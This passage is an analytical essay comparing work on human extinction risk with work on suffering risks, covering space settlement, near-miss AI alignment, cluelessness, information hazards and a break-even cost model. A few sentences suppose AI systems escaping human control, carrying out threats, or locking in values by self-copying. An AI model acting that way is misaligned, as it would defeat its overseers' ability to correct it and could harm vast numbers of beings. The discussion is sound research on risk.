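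New kinds of people will probably appear on Earth too, where enemies live much closer together. Ćirković thinks Torres's argument would therefore justify suppressing diversity on Earth, which he finds repugnant. He adds that the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity.

If humanity doesn't settle the galaxy, an alien species may, and it might be crueller than us. This matters only if such species exist and would reach the same places we would.

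Ćirković also complains that Torres treats all settlement alike. A message to Mars takes minutes, while one between galaxies takes millions of years. Gottlieb makes this point more precise by citing Kevin Kohler, who studied the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and estimated that a government can rule only places its messages reach within about three months and its armies within about six. Mars is close enough, but light takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star. Even an imaginary ship travelling at one and a half times the speed of light would need nearly three years.

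Torres's second premise therefore seems to hold for other stars, even though the conclusion about war is doubtful. The absence of a common authority may be enough to create s-risks, even without war. Ćirković's best argument against interstellar war also supports Baumann's worry that distance and strong defences could protect a tyrant.

Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance of dying out and a 10% chance of coming under a cruel regime. With ten independent settlements, the chance that all of them die out is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one comes under a cruel regime is about 65%. The expected number of settlements under such regimes is ten times higher than with a single settlement. Independence protects humanity from extinction because only one settlement has to survive, but it doesn't protect the people in any settlement that comes under a cruel regime.

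Torres similarly argues that with so many future beings, someone somewhere would run simulations full of agony. Ćirković objects that this leaves out the benefits of such simulations, which he says would compensate for the suffering on even the most suffering-averse moral theories. He is right that the calculation should include benefits, such as the happy settlements in the example. But he is wrong that they would compensate on every moral theory, because on a lexical view no number of happy settlements could make up for extreme suffering in the cruel one.

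Gottlieb counts a future as an s-risk only if lives in it are, on the whole, vastly worse than they would have been otherwise. More beings who could suffer would not be enough. Someone using the historical threshold could therefore agree with him on all the facts and still count the settlement of a thousand stars as an s-risk.

He also discusses six dangers from Daniel Deudney's 2020 book *Dark Skies*: more violent wars, asteroids turned into weapons, weaker regulation, tyranny, the appearance of new species, and hazards nobody has foreseen. *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, notes that Deudney expects people in space to behave much as they have on Earth, whereas Torres worries that they will become very different. Gottlieb usually replies by comparing each danger with what would happen anyway. For instance, a system for deflecting asteroids could be used to aim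 one at Earth, but bases across the solar system could also stop more of the asteroids that would hit Earth naturally.

Gottlieb's answer to Kovic is less complete. Kovic imagines 10 billion people living on Earth about as well as today, 2 billion on Venus with chronic breathing problems after a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and 500,000 on Mars in even worse health. Gottlieb replies that this is better than an Earth with no colonies as long as the colonists' lives are worth living. Many people would agree, but the reply doesn't cover colonists whose lives are worse than not existing. If pressed, Gottlieb would favor settling space, though he has little confidence in some of the assumptions behind this.

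The most thorough recent case on the other side is Peppiatt's book *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), which surveys the risks to human colonists, animals and digital minds. These risks include the spread of factory farming, whereas Gottlieb hopes that colonists will turn to lab-grown meat because livestock are difficult to keep in space. This hope is reasonable for a cramped base on Mars, but less so for a planet with pastures.

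Peppiatt argues that we should not do something now if it meets four conditions:

- it is effectively irreversible;
- it carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe;
- we cannot yet reliably prevent that catastrophe;
- we can postpone it without giving up comparable benefits.

According to Peppiatt, founding self-sufficient, self-governing colonies meets all four, as does creating vast biological or digital populations. Activity within the solar system is less worrying because people may be able to govern it.

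The fourth condition is the easiest to dispute. Many people would accept a 300-year delay if it carried a 0.1% chance of an extinction that colonies would have prevented, but far fewer would accept it if the chance were 10%. The argument also works only if everyone waits, since a single determined group could start an irreversible expansion.

Peppiatt's argument works best against directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other planets with life. Sandberg and Soryl (2025) explain in *To seed or not to seed* that this could protect life from extinction on Earth, but could also create astronomical suffering if sentient animals evolved on the new planets. Sending microbes to a distant star would not help humans survive, so people who value human survival lose very little by waiting.

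### When an AI system is almost aligned

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Solving alignment is an obvious way to reduce the risk that AI causes extinction, but DiGiovanni claims that it is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI.

Aligning AI may not be enough to prevent suffering risks, because an aligned system could serve a cruel owner, or a kind one who didn't care about digital minds. Tomasik's worries about space settlement, for example, apply even if humans stay in control. Systems aligned with rival owners could also threaten each other with atrocities.

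Aligning an AI system may not be necessary to prevent vast suffering, because a system could escape human control without ever creating a mind that suffers. Designers might also be able to remove a system's willingness to carry out threats without teaching it everything people value. Althaus and Gloor compare creating a happy future without vast suffering to hitting a bullseye, and suggest that steering away from the worst outcomes may be easier. However, they also argue that a system indifferent to suffering would create suffering workers or simulations for even the slightest benefit. Preventing a misaligned system from causing suffering would therefore still take some deliberate work.

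Tomasik has also suggested that partial success in aligning an AI system could be worse than failure. A completely indifferent system might kill everyone and use their atoms for something else. A system that had learned most human values would aim for a world with human-like minds in it, so one mistake about how they should live could affect an astronomical number of them. For example, it might try to increase the number of people alive but not their happiness. A reversed sign would be even worse, because a system that had learned exactly what people most want to avoid would then pursue it. Such cases are called near misses.

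The table gives a hypothetical example. Suppose every indifferent system kills all humans.

| Kind of system | Suffering caused | Chance without extra alignment work | Chance with extra alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Near miss | 100 | 5% | 10% |
| Aligned | 0.1 | 15% | 40% |

The extra work lowers the chance that an indifferent system kills everyone from 80% to 50% but raises expected suffering from 5.8 to 10.5 units. With these probabilities, the work increases expected suffering whenever a near miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as an indifferent system. If the work had also cut the chance of a near miss to 2% and made aligned systems correspondingly more likely, expected suffering would have fallen to about 2.5 units. The effect of alignment research on expected suffering therefore depends on whether it mainly turns indifferent systems into near misses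 or near misses into successes.

There are several reasons to expect the better result. Developers will try to align their systems whether or not anyone funds more research, since they want products that do what customers ask. Near misses are therefore already a danger, and careful research may correct them. Also, most mistakes are undirected, so a system with a slightly wrong idea of happiness might produce a dull future much more easily than a hellish one, although Althaus and Gloor think that arrangements of matter containing strong suffering may outnumber those that humans would highly value. Finally, if indifferent systems create many suffering workers, near misses look less bad by comparison.

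In their 2017 paper on superintelligence, Sotala and Gloor suggest that some work to make AI safe will also prevent s-risks, and that there may be safeguards aimed specifically at s-risks. DiGiovanni counts research on reducing near misses among the more robust ways to help. Alignment work as a whole probably lowers s-risk, but this judgement rests on arguments, because nobody has observed a near miss on anything like this scale.

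### When nobody knows the sign

An action has countless effects that an assessor cannot foresee. Many of these give no reason to favor or oppose the action. Delaying a stranger by a minute may change who is born centuries later, but it seems as likely to prevent a tyrant as to produce one. Cluelessness is more serious when there are good arguments both for and against an action and nobody knows how to weigh them.

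A peace treaty might reduce conflict but also speed up the technology that s-risks require. If the first effect removes 3 units of expected suffering and the second adds between 1 and 6, the overall effect ranges from 2 units less suffering to 3 units more. An assessor who uses the midpoint expects half a unit more suffering and opposes the treaty on these grounds. An assessor who sees no reason to prefer any figure in the range cannot say whether the treaty helps.

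In essays published in 2025, DiGiovanni argues that unawareness makes this problem worse. Besides lacking good probabilities for the possible outcomes, people have never thought of many of them and can describe others only vaguely. If the range of estimates has to allow for all of these outcomes, it may include both positive and negative values for almost any action, and someone who gives equal weight to all consequences may have no reason to prefer one action to another.

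One reply is that the unknown effects cancel out, so we can act on those we know. This is reasonable for the delayed stranger, but for the treaty the assessor would need to show that they cancel out, because not knowing an effect is different from knowing that it averages zero. The earlier reply about lock-in means we have to predict over a shorter period, but that doesn't help if nobody has imagined the most important possible lock-in.

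DiGiovanni's earlier guide takes the more practical approach of preferring targeted work, because it changes fewer things that could go wrong. A test for pain in one type of AI system probably has fewer side effects than an attempt to change a country's political culture. The disadvantage of targeted work is that the problem it addresses may never arise, a concern that led Baumann to study risk factors.

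In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding doubts that we are clueless about the long term. He argues that people who disagree with him can still adopt a consequentialist view that doesn't lead to cluelessness, or focus on acting virtuously. Someone who follows this advice has a reason to relieve suffering, but still doesn't know how their actions affect s-risk.

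Cluelessness affects the s-risk answer more than the extinction-risk answer. To judge whether a shelter reduces extinction risk, an assessor has to predict whether people would survive in it, but judging its effect on s-risk also requires predicting what their descendants would do for thousands of years. An assessor can reasonably be confident about the first answer and write "unclear" for the second.

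### Dangerous information

Research is also an intervention, and publishing it can do harm. According to *Conflicting Effects of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a forum post, research on s-risks probably lowers s-risk much more than it lowers extinction risk. Part of that benefit depends on what researchers publish.

Bostrom uses "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. For extinction risk, the standard example is a recipe for a deadly virus. Defenders could use it to develop a vaccine, but that may take years, while a single attacker may need only the recipe.

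This lesson applies well to agential s-risks. A detailed account of how to threaten compassionate people could help a blackmailer, as could a public list of the outcomes a group would give up the most to avoid. Researchers can often discuss how to make threats less effective without explaining how to make effective ones.

For incidental s-risks, secrecy usually does more harm than publication. A company that profits from suffering digital workers already has the technology, but the public doesn't know about the pain. If researchers publish evidence that a popular product can suffer, a few sadists might misuse it, but millions of customers and their governments would learn that there is suffering to stop. Before publishing, researchers should ask who could misuse the information, whether those people already have it, and how many people could use it to protect the victims.

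Information about s-risks can also harm the people who study it. Althaus and Gloor say that thinking regularly about vast suffering is often demotivating and may lead to depression. This is a good reason to avoid gruesome detail that adds nothing to the argument.

### Decisions that one person can make alone

Even well-meaning people can do harm if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several laboratories could each seed a planet with life, and doing so would make the world worse by one unit. Each laboratory makes an honest estimate of the value and acts if its estimate is positive. The errors in these estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A single laboratory has a 16% chance of acting. With five independent laboratories, the chance that at least one acts is 58%, and with twenty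 it is 97%. The laboratory that acts will usually be the one that overestimated the value most.

The usual remedy is to defer to the group, for example by acting only if the average estimate is positive. This applies to panspermia and interstellar colonies, since one launch may be enough and may be irreversible. It applies just as strongly to a pessimist who believes that human extinction would prevent suffering. Acting on that belief would be wrong because it would mean killing people, and it would also risk everyone else's lives on a judgement that almost nobody shares.

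The remedy works less well when people disagree about values. Averaging can cancel errors about facts, but if most of a group don't care about digital minds, the average will reflect their indifference. The victims of an s-risk may have no say. Averaging also does little to correct shared errors, which are a particular danger in a small field whose members read the same essays.

When a decision needs everyone's consent, the opposite problem arises. Suppose twenty governments must all agree to free suffering digital workers, and freeing them would be worth one unit. With the same errors as before, each government has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so the proposal passes only 3% of the time. A unanimity rule that prevents a reckless launch could therefore also keep an existing industry running despite the suffering it causes. For s-risks, it makes sense to require broad agreement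 before creating a vast new population, but not before relieving the suffering of an existing one.

### Likely effects of seven interventions

The table gives rough judgements. "S-risk" means expected suffering if some civilisation survives.

| Intervention | Extinction risk | S-risk | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing war between great powers | Lower | Probably lower | Moderate for extinction, weak for s-risk |
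| Pandemic shelters | Lower | Unclear, perhaps slightly higher | Moderate for extinction, very weak for s-risk |
| General AI alignment research | Lower | Probably lower, but higher if it mainly creates near misses | Arguments only, and people dispute them |
| AI designs that avoid threats and near misses | Little change or slightly lower | Lower | Plausible mechanisms, no direct tests |
| Self-sufficient colonies around other stars | Lower, unless they lead to war | Higher | Good arguments about independence and scale, no observations |
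| Seeding other planets with microbes | No change for humans, lower for life as a whole | Higher if sentient animals evolve | Clear mechanism, unknown probability |
| Stronger norms against causing mass suffering | Little change | Probably lower, though blackmail could become more effective | Weak, with some support from past moral reforms |

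## Setting priorities between the two risks

Some interventions plausibly lower both extinction risk and s-risk, but others help mainly with one. A foundation that can fund either pandemic shelters or AI designs that avoid threats, but not both, needs a way to compare them.

### Maxipok

Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which anyone acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He argues that the resources of the accessible universe will last for billions of years, so settling it a year later wastes less than a billionth of what it could provide, whereas cutting existential risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth. On these figures, one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Torres appeals to maxipok in arguing that we should delay settling space.

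Someone who follows maxipok sorts outcomes into two groups and ignores the differences within each. They assume that any future without an existential catastrophe is good enough, however much better it might have been. Extinction and a galaxy full of suffering both count as existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Bostrom never claimed that they were equally bad, but using a rule of thumb that ignores the difference can lead to bad decisions about s-risks.

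### A break-even model

Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of extinction, which we value at 0. If humanity survives, there is a 1% chance of an s-risk with a value of −*k*, and otherwise the future has a value of 1. The average value of a surviving future is then

0.99 − 0.01*k*

A foundation can pay for one of two projects at the same cost. One cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. The other cuts the chance of the s-risk, if humanity survives, from 1% to 0.9%. Their benefits are

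extinction project = 0.01 × (0.99 − 0.01*k*)

s-risk project = 0.9 × 0.001 × (1 + *k*)

In the second formula, 0.9 is the chance of survival and 1 + *k* is the difference in value between the good future and the s-risk. The table gives the benefits in thousandths of the value of a good future.

| *k* | Extinction project | S-risk project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 45.9 |
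| 99 | 0 | 90.0 |
| 200 | −10.1 | 180.9 |

The extinction project is better than the s-risk project if *k* is below 9 and worse if it is above 9. If *k* is above 99, a surviving future is bad on average, so lowering extinction risk counts as a loss in the model.

Someone following maxipok would look only at the chance of an OK outcome. The extinction project raises it by 0.99 percentage points and the s-risk project by 0.09, so the extinction project looks eleven times better whatever *k* is. That is correct only if *k* is 0, meaning the s-risk is no worse than extinction.

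The value of *k* depends on both facts and morals. If the s-risk contains as much misery as the good future contains happiness, *k* is 1 for a classical utilitarian. It rises to 9 if the s-risk contains nine times as much misery, if the assessor gives suffering nine times the weight of happiness, or if both the ratio and the weight are 3. Two people can therefore agree on *k* for different reasons, and an argument about the size of future populations would change the estimate only of the one who relied on the amount of misery.

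The thresholds also depend strongly on the chance of the s-risk. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, and the s-risk project still reduces that chance by a tenth, the extinction project is better until *k* reaches 99 and becomes harmful only above 999. Nobody can estimate the chance of an s-risk to within a factor of ten, so the model is more useful for identifying the assumptions behind a person's priorities than for choosing those priorities.

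### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is that survivors of different dangers may face different s-risks. It gives every surviving future a 1% chance of an s-risk, but preventing extinction adds only the futures in which humanity would otherwise have died out. A world that narrowly escapes a nuclear war may still be full of hostile, heavily armed states, while one that narrowly escapes an asteroid may be much like any other.

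Suppose the s-risk is 5% in the worlds that an anti-war project saves. The project is then worth 0.01 × (0.95 − 0.05*k*), which is negative when *k* exceeds 19 rather than 99. The value of *k* above which the s-risk project is worth more falls much less, from 9 to about 6. So this omission matters little to someone choosing between two good projects, but it matters a great deal to a pessimist who wonders whether an extinction project does any good.

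How the war is prevented also matters. If states avoid it by learning to cooperate, the worlds they save may be safer than average, but if they avoid it only because one side's missiles fail to launch, the states will still be hostile to each other.

The model also values extinction at exactly 0. Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) points out that extinction would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, the world's population at the time. For a total utilitarian, these deaths are a small loss compared with all the future lives. But as Thorstad notes, some philosophers deny that improving the lives of people who would otherwise not exist makes the world better. Anyone with this view would value the good future at much less than 1, and their main reason to prevent extinction would be the deaths of present people. That reason doesn't depend on whether the far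 future is good. Some theorists, discussed in Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?*, think that humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of future people, which may be a further reason to prevent extinction.

Finally, the good future's value of 1 is net of any suffering it contains. Someone who gives suffering enough extra weight may consider that future bad overall, and so think that preventing extinction makes things worse even if there is no s-risk.

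### Whether survival is good on average

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) try to work out whether the average future in which humanity survives is better than nothing. They assume that nearly all future beings will live in futures where humanity's descendants settle space, so the answer depends mainly on those futures.

Extrapolating from today's world doesn't settle whether total welfare in the future would be positive or negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled humans, farmed animals and wild animals spreading to other planets. If each animal's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, the total is positive because happy humans dominate. If it is weighted by the square root of that number, small wild animals count for far more and the total is negative.

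Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main, more general argument is that future agents with powerful technology will create happy minds on purpose far more often than miserable ones. These agents may value what we would value after careful reflection, what seems neutral to us, or exactly what we would most want to avoid, but there are so many possible goals that a complete reversal of ours seems unlikely. The welfare of a mind designed for happiness should also far exceed the incidental suffering of a mind designed for work. They conclude that settling space is bad in expectation only on relatively strongly suffering-focused views.

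Critics reply that vast suffering doesn't require reversed values, as factory farming shows. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects could outweigh the effects future agents intend, and they leave open how the two compare. Suppose a civilisation devotes 1% of its resources to creating happy minds and the rest to an economy whose workers suffer. If the happy minds produce 100 times as much happiness per unit of resources as the economy produces suffering, total happiness and total suffering are almost equal. If the ratio is 10, there is about ten times as much suffering as happiness. Nobody knows this ratio, so their argument supports optimism about deliberate acts more than about the overall balance of happiness and suffering.

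There is also a moral objection to simply adding up happiness and suffering. On that view, a world of nothing but blissful lives is worse than some world with enormous numbers of people in torment, as long as the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Giving suffering a greater but finite weight doesn't avoid it, because adding more barely happy lives can always make up the difference. A lexical view avoids it, but implies that a tiny drop in the intensity of pain should matter more than any number of victims. Both kinds of view have implications that are hard to accept, so it seems unreasonable to be certain of either.

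*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, another response to the article, also focuses on uncertainties about whether preventing extinction is worthwhile. Gloor instead writes about priorities under "downside-focused" values, which are mainly concerned with reducing bad things such as suffering. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy*, a list of publications with summaries, these values imply that reducing s-risks is probably more promising than work that mainly reduces extinction risk. In the model, this requires only that *k* be above 9, not the much stronger claim that preventing extinction is harmful.

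### Leaving the decision to our descendants

If we don't know whether settling space would be good, we could let our descendants decide. They may understand the question better, and they can still choose not to settle, whereas extinction would remove the choice. This is an argument from option value, the benefit of keeping a decision open.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option value is fairly small, although it supports their conclusion. Future people who decided on moral grounds not to settle space would need good values, enough selflessness to forgo the profits and enough coordination to stop everyone else. People like that would probably settle space humanely anyway. The worst futures are those controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use the option. In one of their models, where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, option value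 adds only 0.07.

Tomasik has a similar doubt. He expects that if people discovered a vast new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. Option value is therefore a weak reason to be relaxed about s-risks and a better reason to improve the judgement of whoever will make the decision.

### If others settle space instead

If humans go extinct, another species that evolves on Earth might settle space instead, or aliens might. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that these other civilisations would probably share fewer of our considered values, which gives pessimists about human settlement a reason to see preventing extinction more favourably. Optimists have less reason to change their view, since aliens might do good as well.

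Tomasik tested this with hypothetical numbers. Suppose settlement by compassionate humans would cause 0.5 units of suffering and settlement by aliens would cause 1. Human settlement then causes less suffering on average only if the chance of aliens taking our place is above 50%. But humans might lose control of settlement, for instance to an AI system with arbitrary goals. If the chance of that is 50% and the result would be as bad as alien settlement, human settlement causes 0.75 units on average. For human settlement to cause less suffering, the chance of aliens taking our place must then be above 75%, which Tomasik finds hard to believe given how little we know about alien life.

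We can represent the possibility of other settlers in the break-even model by giving extinction a negative value. If that value is −0.5, the s-risk project is the better choice when *k* is above 14 instead of 9, and preventing extinction becomes a loss when *k* is above 149 instead of 99. This strengthens the case for preventing extinction, but not enough to settle the question for anyone with a very high *k*.

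### Improving the future as well as securing it

Since 2025, William MacAskill and others at the research organisation Forethought have argued that longtermists should pay more attention to the quality of the future. MacAskill and Guive Assadi make the case against maxipok in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They divide the benefit of any action into two parts:

benefit = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × present value of the future without one) + (new chance of avoiding catastrophe × change in that value)

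They use "catastrophe" to mean an existential catastrophe. If we read it as extinction, the first part is the benefit of the extinction project above and the second part is the benefit of the s-risk project.

Their example is a choice about whether to create a world government. Without one, bioterrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. With one, that risk is zero, but permanent authoritarian control makes all later civilisation 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Someone who follows maxipok would choose the government and lose 4% of the value of the future.

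On their analysis, Maxipok would be justified if nearly every possible future were either very good or close to worthless, and we could only move the world from one kind of future to the other. They call this assumption Dichotomy. One defence of it is that any sufficiently good civilisation will gradually find its way to the best future. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was right and not care, or might avoid learning it. Another defence is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times better than typical uses, which would make everything else nearly worthless by comparison. But if different groups each controlled part of the universe, the total value would depend on how much the groups with the best values controlled, and could lie anywhere between the extremes.

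These are strong objections to Dichotomy, and s-risks strengthen them. Even if all other futures fell into two groups, a galaxy full of suffering could be far worse than both.

Improving the future and reducing s-risks are still different goals. In the break-even model, making the good future 1% better is worth 8.9 thousandths whatever *k* is, which is about what either project is worth when *k* is 9. Suppose nine decent societies share a galaxy with one that tortures its inhabitants. Improving art and science in the nine would make the future better but wouldn't help any of the victims in the tenth. Someone with a lexical view would see no reason to fund those improvements while the torture continued.

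In practice, the two programmes have much in common. Forethought suggests delaying irreversible decisions, requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and preventing any single country or company from controlling advanced AI. It also lists the legal treatment of digital minds among the decisions that may become permanent. Most of these measures would probably reduce s-risks, though people might support them to help good societies flourish rather than to protect the victims of bad ones.

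### Caution about risk

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that risk aversion can turn the longtermist case for preventing extinction into a case for hastening it. He uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, in which a cautious person starts from the worst outcome and gives possible improvements less weight than their probability. In a simple version, the weight is the square of the probability, so a 90% chance of getting at least a given outcome counts as 81% and a 20% chance counts as 4%.

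Applying this rule to the break-even model makes little difference, because the good future is so likely in the model that even a cautious person gives it nearly full weight. The value of *k* above which preventing extinction counts as a loss falls only from 99 to about 90.

The result changes if the good future is unlikely. Suppose surviving humans have only a 20% chance of it and a 79% chance of a future with no net value. Preventing extinction then counts as a loss when *k* is above 20 without risk aversion, or above about 3.7 with the squared weights. Pettigrew's challenge is therefore most serious for people who think most of the value of the future comes from a small chance of utopia.

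Forethought describes another way to reach this pessimistic result. It may seem that a happy civilisation of a hundred billion people already has much of the value that any future could have, but that making an enormous hell larger would always make it worse. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so the worst possible future would be over 10²² times as bad as the happy civilisation is good. Even a chance of about one in 10²² of that future would make survival bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi use this argument against defences of maxipok that assume goodness has an upper limit. The result depends entirely on a tiny probability, though, and an assessor who left out the least likely outcomes would get the opposite answer.

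### The time of perils

In Thorstad's model, halving this century's extinction risk is worth little if later centuries remain just as dangerous. Anyone who believes in both high risk and astronomical stakes must therefore also accept the time of perils hypothesis, the view that the present danger will soon pass for good.

The table shows how much halving this century's risk is worth, assuming the risk is 20% this century, stays there for some further centuries, and falls to 0.1% per century once the danger has passed.

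| Further dangerous centuries | Benefit, in centuries of present value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 20 | 1.6 |

The later risk must also be extremely low. If it settles at 1% instead of 0.1%, the benefit in the first row falls from 100 centuries to 10. Supporters of the hypothesis hope that humanity will become wiser, that richer societies will buy more safety, or that settlements on other planets will survive a disaster on Earth. Thorstad argues that none of these is a good reason to expect the risk to fall so far so soon.

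The case for reducing s-risks needs only part of this assumption. If any civilisation has a 20% chance of dying out each century, even a cruel industry that nobody ever reforms lasts five centuries on average. For the industry to last much longer, its own civilisation has to be safe from extinction, whether or not others are. A world government that watched every laboratory could prevent most accidental extinctions, and the same surveillance would make the government very hard to overthrow. It is therefore quite plausible that most civilisations are fragile but some of the worst ones would be durable. If 99% of cruel industries last five centuries and 1% last a thousand centuries, the average is about 15 centuries, and the durable ones account for two-thirds of it.

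S-risk prevention also has to last, so a supporter of s-risk work must either expect some form of lock-in or argue that the harm within a single century would be large enough to justify the priority. A huge digital population might make the harm that large, but a huge happy population would raise the value of preventing extinction in the same way.

S-risk work can be worthwhile without a time of perils for extinction, but its largest claims depend on lock-in. Forethought considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. AI systems might enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves exactly and checking the copies against the original, and the distances between stars might allow whoever settles a star system first to defend it forever. These mechanisms are plausible, but the estimate of their likelihood is a judgement.

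### Why pessimists still oppose raising extinction risk

In the break-even model, an increase in extinction risk counts as a gain when *k* is above 99. The authors who worry most about suffering still oppose increasing that risk.

The best reason not to raise the risk of extinction is that doing so would endanger billions of people who haven't agreed to it. Most moral views, including many that give priority to reducing suffering, forbid killing innocent people for the sake of a better total, a limit philosophers call a side constraint. This constraint lies outside the model and doesn't depend on the value of *k*, so no new estimate of future suffering could remove it. A strict negative utilitarian, who cares only about the total amount of suffering, would not accept the constraint and would need other reasons.

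Disasters usually leave survivors. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that catastrophes that make war more likely could lead to AI arms races and make compromise harder. Suppose *k* is 200 and a disaster has a 1% chance of killing everyone and, if it doesn't, doubles the chance of an s-risk to 2%. Even by the pessimist's own calculation, the expected value of the future falls from about −1 to about −3.

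Moral uncertainty is a weaker reason to protect human survival than it first appears, even though extinction is irreversible. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance to a view on which *k* is 3 and a 30% chance to a view on which it is 400. The average is 122, which would imply that survival is bad, although they think the first view is probably right. The second view dominates the average only because its numbers are larger. Forethought warns about the same problem when we compare the best futures under different moral theories. There is no agreed way to put different theories on one scale, so it is safer not to let one of them determine such a decision. Moral uncertainty then supports leaving human survival alone because of a rule against gambling on one's own theory, not because of the averages.

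Tomasik's main reason is cooperation. He argues that those who keep developing technology will eventually hold most of the world's power, and that they will tend to be people who want to settle space. People worried about suffering have a tiny chance of getting everything they want by opposing them, but a much better chance of getting part of it through compromise. They could accept space settlement in return for safeguards, such as a ban on spreading wildlife or on running simulations that suffer. In a hypothetical case, a campaign with a 1% chance of preventing 100 units of suffering would prevent one unit in expectation, while a bargain with a 30% chance of preventing 20 units would prevent six.

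He compares the choice to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both do worse if both act selfishly. The break-even model can produce this situation. For example, one donor might think *k* is 3 and another might think it is 50, and each has enough money for one project. They could also pay for joint projects, such as treaties against war, each of which delivers 60% of the benefit of the extinction project and 60% of the benefit of the s-risk project.

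| | *k* = 3 donor's valuation | *k* = 50 donor's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays for their favourite project | 13.2 | 50.8 |
| Both pay for joint projects | 15.8 | 61.0 |
| They pay for a joint project and the other donor does not | 11.5 | 35.4 |
| The other donor pays for a joint project and they do not | 17.5 | 76.4 |

Both donors prefer two joint projects to two separate ones, but each would do best if only the other cooperated. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies for the repeated game were never the first to act selfishly. Tomasik recommends the same policy, including being willing to stop cooperating temporarily if the other side ignores concerns about suffering.

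This is a good argument about funding and policy, where the same people meet repeatedly. It has less force for an irreversible act, because there may be no later round in which anyone can respond. The case against such an act has to rest mainly on the side constraint. The bargain is also uncertain, because a field with a few dozen researchers has little to offer in return for concessions, and nobody today can bind the settlers of a distant star. The best hope is that many safeguards require little sacrifice. Most people who want to settle space have no wish to torture anyone, so they may agree to a ban without demanding much in exchange.

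Tomasik also fears a backlash in which the public associates concern about suffering with violence, much as the Unabomber damaged the reputation of critics of technology. Almost everyone already wants less suffering, and hostility could waste that support. This is a good practical reason for a small movement to avoid confrontation, but it concerns only how others would react, so on its own it would be a poor reason not to endanger people.

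### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists often compare causes by their importance (how much good solving the problem would do), neglectedness (how few people and resources are devoted to it) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). The break-even model covers importance, but includes neglectedness and tractability only implicitly, through its assumption that both projects cost the same.

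S-risks are clearly more neglected, since probably fewer than 50 people worked on them explicitly in 2022. How much this matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose each doubling of a field produces as much progress as the one before. Adding one person to a field of 50 then achieves about twenty times as large a share of that progress as adding one to a field of 1,000. This advantage would disappear if doubling s-risk research did only a twentieth as much to reduce s-risks as doubling extinction research did to reduce extinction risks.

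A field can also be small because people know how to do little in it. 80,000 Hours only "sometimes" recommends working on s-risks, because it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priorities. It describes current work as mostly research and recruitment, and thinks people should understand the area well before attempting anything more substantial. By contrast, a donor who wants to reduce extinction risk can already fund vaccine work or asteroid-tracking telescopes, and can check whether the vaccine works or how many asteroids the telescope finds.

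Tractability is therefore currently the weakest part of the case for s-risk work. It is probably weakest for broad efforts such as improving international cooperation, which already involve many people and have effects that are hard to trace. Narrower technical work looks more promising, such as the research 80,000 Hours mentions on how AI systems interact with one another and on preventing mistakes in their design from having extremely bad results. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that avoiding the worst AI outcomes is more neglected than conventional AI safety work, which aims for a very specific good outcome. Only some AI safety work focuses on avoiding the worst outcomes, so a donor can't assume that a general AI safety grant will do much to reduce s-risks.

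The lack of proven projects is also a reason to pay for some research now. If a few years of work found a cheap way to prevent even one important kind of s-risk, the comparison could change completely. If they found nothing, the donor would have lost a small sum and gained better grounds for preferring extinction work.

### Dividing a budget

A donor who knew *k*, and whose projects did not become less effective with more funding, should spend the whole budget on the risk where it would do more good. In practice, splitting a budget is easier to justify, because a small field runs out of good projects quickly.

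Suppose a foundation has five equal grants. Each extinction grant achieves as much as the extinction project in the model. The first s-risk grant achieves as much as the s-risk project, and each later one achieves half as much as the one before. If *k* is 5, all five grants should go to extinction work. If *k* is 20, two should go to s-risks, and if *k* is 50, four should. A foundation that considers these three values equally likely should act as if *k* were 25, which again means two grants for s-risks.

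This division stays the same for any *k* from about 17 to 30. It would change if the foundation learned that s-risk researchers could use more money well, or that the first grant had achieved nothing.

The two kinds of work also make each other more valuable. When *k* is 99, preventing extinction has no value because the futures in which humanity survives have an average value of zero. If s-risk research halves the chance of the s-risk to 0.5%, it raises that average to 0.5 and the value of the extinction project to 0.005. Preventing extinction also matters for s-risk work that makes human-led futures kinder, since that work has no effect if humanity dies out first.

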